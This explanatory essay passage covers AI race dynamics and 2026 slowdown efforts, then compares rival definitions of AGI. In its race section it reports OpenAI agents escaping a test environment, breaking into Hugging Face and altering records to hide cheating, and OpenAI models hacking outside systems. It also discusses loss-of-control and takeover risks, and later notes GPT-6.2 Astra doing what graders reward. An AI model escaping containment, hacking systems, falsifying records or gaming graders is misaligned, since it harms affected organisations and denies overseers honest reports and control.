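In the formula, a bigger lead makes the leader safer. With an enmity of 0.5, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Anthropic uses a similar idea when it argues for keeping democracies ahead of China. Its case rests on the democracies' large lead in computing power and on the US export controls that protect it. Amodei says that any slowdown by democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes".

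A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work rather than to get further ahead. The lead also has to be long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks it would take many years (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, and the leads among US companies are shorter still.

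In the model, a leader that slows down alone does lose its lead to a rival, but the result is less bad than the usual objection to slowing down implies. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a leader that is 0.2 ahead commits to complete safety whatever its rival does. The runner-up can then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20% instead of 60%. The leader does equally well either way, because an 80% chance of a rival's success is worth as much to it as a 40% chance of its own. With a lead of only 0.1, it would do more than twice as well by giving up the race.

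The promise has to be binding, because once the runner-up has relaxed, the leader could win the race back by dropping a few precautions, and the runner-up knows this. The promise also helps less if a third team is close behind the second, since those two would still race each other. The model also assumes that the new leader is no more reckless than the old one, which people who worry about China dispute.

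### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) examine the case for a race to superintelligence between countries, mainly the United States and China. People who want the US to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other countries understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if they are true, racing is dangerous in three ways.

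One risk is war, because if China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, attacking the project's data centres might seem safer than waiting. The US could hardly hide a project that needs so many chips, researchers and power stations. China might not attack if its spies could steal the research, but then the US would have no lead. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

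Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to the country that built it. The country's lead would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for others to catch up or intervene, and that speed would leave very little time to learn how to control it.

The last danger is that a company, official or agency that controlled such a system could overpower its domestic opponents as easily as foreign ones. The US might lose its own democracy in the process of beating an authoritarian rival.

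This is a good reply to anyone who expects a decisive lead. Someone who expects only a profitable one can ignore it, but no longer has the best reason for racing whatever the risks. False beliefs matter too, because a country might start a war over an advantage that would never have existed. The danger of losing control, by contrast, depends on what the AI can really do.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Their example uses these payoffs:

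| What a country does | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 |

On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. But the figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on racing alone being worth 2. If it were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who think superintelligence will be easy to control, and that their own side would use it well, probably value racing alone that highly.

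Even a country that takes the danger seriously can have a reason to race. In one example, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If the US regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build superintelligence because that is the smaller risk.

Katzke and Futerman's solution is an agreement under which each side can verify the other's compliance. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That is less plausible for AI companies in 2026 than it was for a secret government programme, because the companies automate their research with the same kinds of chips and agents that serve their customers.

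### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to follow a strategy similar to the one recommended in the model. The company warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

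The promise is weak because OpenAI decides whether it applies. A rival has to share OpenAI's values, care enough about safety and be close to AGI, and each of these conditions is open to dispute. The charter also left the details to later agreements. If any rival qualifies, Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI is still competing with it. A clause like this could calm a race only if rivals expected OpenAI to honour it, and there is little sign that they do.

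### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing much the same problem. It warns that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. By September it had 1,386 signatures, according to a later version.

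Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. They could slow their own companies, but they asked for help in slowing everyone. People in a trust dilemma would do this, but so would people who wanted credit for caution without giving anything up, since the statement committed nobody to anything.

The AI Futures Project published a more ambitious plan the same month. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

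Two events then made the danger more concrete. In July, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They divided up the work on message boards and altered records to hide their cheating. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026) describes both events and reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then put the risk of mass extinction from AI this decade at more than 10%.

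On September 12, Amodei published his plan for slowing AI development. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them, but that today's models would give safety researchers plenty to study in the extra time.

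His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and a speed limit on self-improvement.

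Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman and Hassabis had also agreed by the end of the day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed too, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had disagreed two days earlier.

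Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI, and said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He did not think companies needed to wait for a law, or for an exemption from competition law, before acting on safety. But competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, because it exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious of all three.

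David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that slowing down would let China catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit them. The two objections conflict, since a company that took the dare would be helping China catch up. But the dare is a fair test of the companies' sincerity. Berkowitz notes that volunteering for limits might also be the industry's only way to avoid harsher ones, with elections approaching and lawmakers demanding action.

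### The White House accord

On September 29, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he wanted the government to use for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft was not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

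- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any help it could give with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and to make sure their models don't hack into other systems. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow but creates none. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

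None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord could still make a race somewhat safer, because a company that knows its rivals have auditors has less reason to fear that they are cutting corners. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, so it gives them little of the assurance they need in a trust dilemma. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

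According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the executives behaved as the race model predicts. That doesn't show that competition was the cause, since companies with no close rivals also ignore warnings.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

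Anthropic partly took up Sacks's dare on November 30. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. According to Amodei, outside evaluators had already begun working inside the company.

The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The median effect in the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training can use better methods when it starts than it would have in November.

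The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it throughout rapid self-improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long it would delay superintelligence, while Lifland estimated its effect on two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
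|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay is longer than the waiting period because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. The estimates agree well, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Even the 60-day rule would give safety researchers only about four months, whereas Amodei hopes for a year or two.

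Critics found the offer much too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After seeing that the offer was 14 days, he changed that figure to 85.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. They might have fallen if investors had thought the six-week delay would make Anthropic lose a decisive lead. Perhaps investors don't believe in such a lead, or perhaps they saw that the delay would change little.

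Amodei, the AI company leader who has argued hardest for slowing down, wants a law that would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company and let a regulator lengthen it. His company, Anthropic, could adopt that period today without a law, but has chosen 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces the company's caution.

As of early December the law was still only a proposal, and no promise to slow down was legally binding. The main changes were at Anthropic, which had evaluators in its offices, delayed the start of one training run and added a short wait before using new models. None of these changes stops OpenAI or Google from going faster, and a law that did would not stop China. In November Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents. The AI Futures Project wants the US to go much further, pausing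 AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious and then negotiating a joint slowdown. Under its plan, the US would resume research if China insisted on racing, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

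## What the rival definitions of AGI measure

Companies that disagree about how fast to develop AGI also disagree about what it is. A definition of AGI has to specify a kind of test, a passing mark and a group of people to compare the AI with. The main definitions differ so much on these points that a model can meet one easily and fail another.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Few people noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book about building thinking machines. The phrase then caught on among researchers.

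Goertzel and Legg wanted the term AGI to contrast with narrow AI, the single-purpose systems that most researchers worked on in the 1990s. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked about real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase".

"General" originally described how many things a system could do, not how well it did them. In that sense, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI therefore arrived with language models. He and Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay, on the grounds that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He thinks predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language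 can go on to learn almost anything else.

Musser points out that language and reasoning are separate in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that they are not separate in the models. His definition is easy to apply, but unlike the later ones it has no passing mark, so a system could count as AGI while being bad at everything.

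### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). An advantage of this definition is that employers already judge how well people work and put a price on their work.

But whether an AI does "most" work depends on how we measure work. Imagine an economy with 60 office workers and 40 manual workers who all work the same hours, but in which each office worker earns twice as much as each manual worker. An AI that does 80% of the office work and none of the manual work does 48% of all work measured by hours and 60% measured by wages, so it would count as AGI only if we measure by wages.

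The definition also leaves open which humans AGI must outperform. Outperforming an average accountant is much easier than outperforming the best one, and a company that already employs good accountants would care only about the second.

The value of work also changes when machines take it over. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now, because machines do nearly all the work that those farmers did by hand. Those machines are not close to AGI. People moved to other jobs, which became the valuable ones. If AI makes office work cheap, the work that only people can do will likewise become a bigger share of the economy, and a system will have to do more of that work to count as AGI.

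OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI's work with that of professionals in dozens of occupations. It would be the obvious evidence, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft once used a much cruder measure, $100 billion in profit, which measures AI's commercial success more than its abilities.

### Google DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's stages

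A single threshold allows only a yes-or-no answer, so both labs have also published scales. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates an AI system's performance separately from its breadth. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, is a "virtuoso" but narrow system on this scale, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces part of the scale. In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff about its own five-stage scale.

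| Level | Google DeepMind: performance of a general system | OpenAI: kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person | Chatbots |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Human-level problem solvers |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents that take actions |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | AI that helps with invention |
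| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | AI that does the work of an organisation |

Google DeepMind's scale compares AI with people who have the relevant skill, so an AI translator counts as competent only if it beats half of human translators, not half of the public. To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach that standard on most mental tasks. The standard is clear in principle, but applying it requires someone to choose the tasks and test skilled people on all of them. Researchers have done this for single skills, but not for anything close to the whole range.

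OpenAI's stages describe products, roughly in the order the company expected to build them. AGI is not one of the stages. Goldman asked whether AGI was level 5, level 4 or a level 6 that OpenAI had not mentioned. Goldman also suggested that the vagueness might be deliberate, because declaring AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI at the time.

AI also did not have to finish one stage before starting on the next. In 2024 OpenAI's executives thought they were at level 1 and close to level 2. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An unreleased model produced the proof, which reasonably counts as level 4 work. Yet OpenAI's level 3 agents still make mistakes that a new employee would not.

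### A test battery for the well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI may be extremely dangerous, and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, so the definition has supporters who disagree about much else.

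Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and finding which results rise and fall together. The theory underlies most modern intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
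| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a text, composing one | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list of digits, following a film | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recalling a story after a delay | 0% | 0% |
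| Retrieving long-term memories | Naming things without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Seeing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The battery sets a clearer human standard than OpenAI's definition. It covers what one educated person can typically do, rather than the combined expertise of every profession, and leaves out physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't predict how many jobs AI will automate, and they call their target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

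The total is harder to interpret. With equal weights, keeping a beat and transcribing speech count as much as all of mathematics. A high total can also hide a complete failure in one area. A model with full marks on nine abilities that couldn't form lasting memories would score 90%, although a person with that condition would need constant care. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 a score of zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another alternative to the total.

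GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, the score would reach 100% in early 2029, but only if models also improved at storing memories, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. Without progress there, the total would stop at 90%.

Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) follows up the lab's levels of AGI with a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

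### Learning as efficiently as a person

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks tests should measure how quickly a system learns something new rather than how skilled it is, because a company can produce skill with enough training data. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI accordingly in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn anything that people can learn, just as efficiently.

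Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a similar objection. He told Musser that current models need most of the internet, whereas a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn far better from it.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes, so a program that tries everything scores poorly.

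To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This is a slightly tougher standard than the average person's performance, because it excludes players who did not finish the level.

Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. The first two rows below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and the one for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

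| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model retains. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

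Memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. The fair comparison uses the standard setup for both models, where Astra's score is still about eight times Sol's.

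OpenAI has a good case that the adapted setup is closer to the human test, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize also has a good case for keeping the standard setup, because it lets companies' models compete under the same conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to handle. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

Astra used about half as many actions as people, on average, to learn these games, and it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions than people in the 25 public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). People still cost far less, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game before bonuses.

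ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real-world situations often lack.

### Hassabis's high bar, Legg's low one and Amodei's substitute

For AGI, Demis Hassabis requires human-level ability across the full range of what minds can do, including the rarest achievements, so his standard is in effect the best person in each field. He has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* calls this the Einstein Test.

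The date makes the test hard but fair. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The AI would have to recognize that these ideas belonged together. Solving a famous open problem is different, because somebody has already stated what counts as a solution.

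The Einstein Test would be difficult to run. Companies now train models on far more text than exists from before 1911, and one modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. The engineers would also know the answer and might unintentionally steer the model towards it. A pass would be impressive, but a failure would be only weak evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed.

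Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a much lower standard. It requires AI to do the mental tasks that people can typically do, but not to match Einstein or even a good lawyer. The best way to test it would be to search for tasks that most people find easy and the AI cannot do. The standard could still be hard to meet, because a model that proves theorems can fail it by misunderstanding a simple request.

Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, do everything a person can do through a computer, and work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each much faster than a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

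That definition is more concrete than most, and it suits someone who wants to predict AI's effects on the world. But it combines the AI's ability with the number of chips its owner has, so the same model could count as powerful AI at Google but not at a small company.

### GPT-6.2 Astra under each definition

GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test case because it is one of the strongest models on sale and one of the most uneven. Mowshowitz thinks it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants and often does whatever an automatic grader would reward.

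Other early users made similar complaints in public, according to 凤凰网. The developer Theo Browne called the model OpenAI's worst release ever, although he also found it excellent at reviewing code and astonishingly good at using a computer. One test ran for seven days without progress. Some OpenAI engineers had reportedly gone back to a different model for daily work.

| Definition | Human standard | Does GPT-6.2 Astra pass? | Main reason |
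|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | None | Yes | It handles an open-ended range of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | People at work | Cannot be judged | Nobody has measured "most" work, and it does no manual work |
| Levels of AGI, Emerging | Unskilled people | Yes | Earlier chatbots already qualified |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Median skilled adult | Cannot be judged | It may pass, but nobody has tested enough tasks |
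| OpenAI's fifth stage | An organisation | No | People still direct its work |
| Test battery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | Probably not | Models still form few lasting memories from use |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Median player who finished | No | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | Median player who finished | Yes | 100% |
| Full human range (Hassabis) | The best people in every field | No | Hassabis expects this to take two to three more years |
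| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Typical person | Probably not | It misunderstands simple requests |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Nobel Prize winners | No | Its judgement is too unreliable for long unsupervised work |

Some of these verdicts are judgement calls. Someone who counts notes and saved files as memory might pass Astra on more of the test battery. Epoch AI found that the model fell short of what it expects of its employees, who are not typical people.

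The table would also look better for OpenAI if it combined the abilities of all the company's models, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against this. For example, an unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Abilities spread over several systems don't make any one of them general, though the distinction may not matter to a user who can use them all through one product.

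### Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Speaking for himself in another interview, he said, "I do think we're there."

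A few days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). His remarks conflict less with OpenAI's announcement of the AGI era than they seem to, because the company risks little by announcing it if the term has no agreed meaning and no legal effect.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia then said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cited OpenAI's economic definition alongside their remarks, but neither man showed that Astra met it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's remark as a claim about history. Astra might begin an era without being AGI itself, just as the first smartphone began the smartphone era without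 most of the features of later ones. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI".

Those who disagreed gave more specific reasons. Marcus thought Astra was an impressive advance, but argued in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that success on ARC-AGI doesn't prove AGI, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have their own test of ten very different tasks, and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI and that there may never be a single test of the whole. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

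Google DeepMind holds that AGI is close but not here. In September it launched an institute to study what comes after AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In October Hassabis said he expected AGI in two to three years, sooner than he had thought. On November 25 Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

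Legg is forecasting an easier milestone than Hassabis, typical human ability rather than the full human range, so his forecast is less bold than it sounds. Hassabis's forecast runs from late 2028 to late 2029. Both men would be right if AI reached typical human ability by the end of 2027 and the full human range a year or so later.

### Why the definitions don't converge

Most people improve at related skills together, so "human level" works as a rough summary of a person's abilities. AI's abilities are much more uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, but no human mathematician has a profile like this.

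The rating of such an uneven system depends on how one combines its results. Suppose a model beats 99.9% of skilled people at six tasks out of ten and only 20% of them at the other four. Its average is the 68th percentile. It would count as Competent by Google DeepMind's rule, because it beats the typical skilled person at most tasks. Anyone who needs all ten tasks done well has to judge the model by its worst result, which is poor at the 20th percentile.

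"Human level" also doesn't specify which humans. The standards above include the median puzzle player, the well-educated adult, the skilled professional and Einstein. No human has ever met Hassabis's definition, since nobody is the best at everything. Supporters of a high standard can reply that AGI should match what the human brain is capable of, which includes Einstein's achievements.

Passing a test has not settled the question either, because observers can conclude that the test was too narrow rather than that the machine is general. They have usually done so, including with chess, Go and conversation. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* likewise criticizes the definition of AGI for changing whenever machines master something new.

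This often happens because the test really was too narrow, though it can look like bad faith. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open-weight model on a single graphics card, with no internet connection. Its score came from many separate engineering choices, such as compressing the model and keeping files of confirmed rules. Few people would call that system AGI, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 evidently requires much less than general intelligence.

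The definitions were also written for different purposes. Gubrud was worried about weapons, OpenAI wanted a goal for a company, and Chollet wanted to point researchers towards a neglected problem. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to find out which abilities were missing. A better test cannot resolve these differences, because they are about what to measure.

### Dropping the term or keeping it

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The most obvious is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing and so never discuss what they want.

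Vagueness also makes for bad science, because a claim about progress towards AGI is hard to refute if nobody has defined the term. Each definition contains a judgement about which abilities matter, even when it looks purely technical. OpenAI's definition, for example, counts only work that earns money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such a goal survives because it suits people's incentives, though nobody has shown that it is the right one for science or society. They call this a "goal lottery".

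Another trap is "generality debt". A developer who promises that a system will do anything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. The remaining trap is that talk of AGI helps to shut some disciplines and communities out of the decisions. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

They were also sceptical of ARC-AGI, predicting that it would become one more leaderboard for researchers to compete on, with extra publicity. The 2026 results partly support this, since the contest led to a great deal of tuning for one test. But the winners had to publish their methods, and the games exposed a weakness in how models keep track of what they have learned.

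Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI and even more open to dispute. They also concede that contested words can be useful. People have never agreed on what privacy or fairness means, and the arguments have helped people adapt both ideas to new technology.

People who want to keep the term AGI can make a similar point. It names a real distinction between AI that does one job and AI that could do most of them, and governments have reason to prepare for the second. Dropping the term wouldn't stop companies from trying to build such AI. The replacements have the same problem. "Superintelligence" has become a brand name at Meta and Microsoft, "recursive self-improvement" has at least two meanings, and the meaning of "powerful AI" depends on which fields count as relevant.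 *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) criticizes AGI for having become "a term of hype", but proposes a better test for it.

The critics are right that the term "AGI" means little without a stated definition. A forecast of "AGI by 2028" can be proved wrong only if the speaker says what would count as AGI, such as a score of 95% on the ten-ability battery.

None of these definitions measures whether AI can do AI research, which is what the argument for racing depends on. A model that could automate a laboratory could still lose marks for a poor sense of rhythm, and one that met Legg's minimum could be no more useful to a research team than an average member of the public. Scientific American argues that what matters for superintelligence is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself, whatever people call it.

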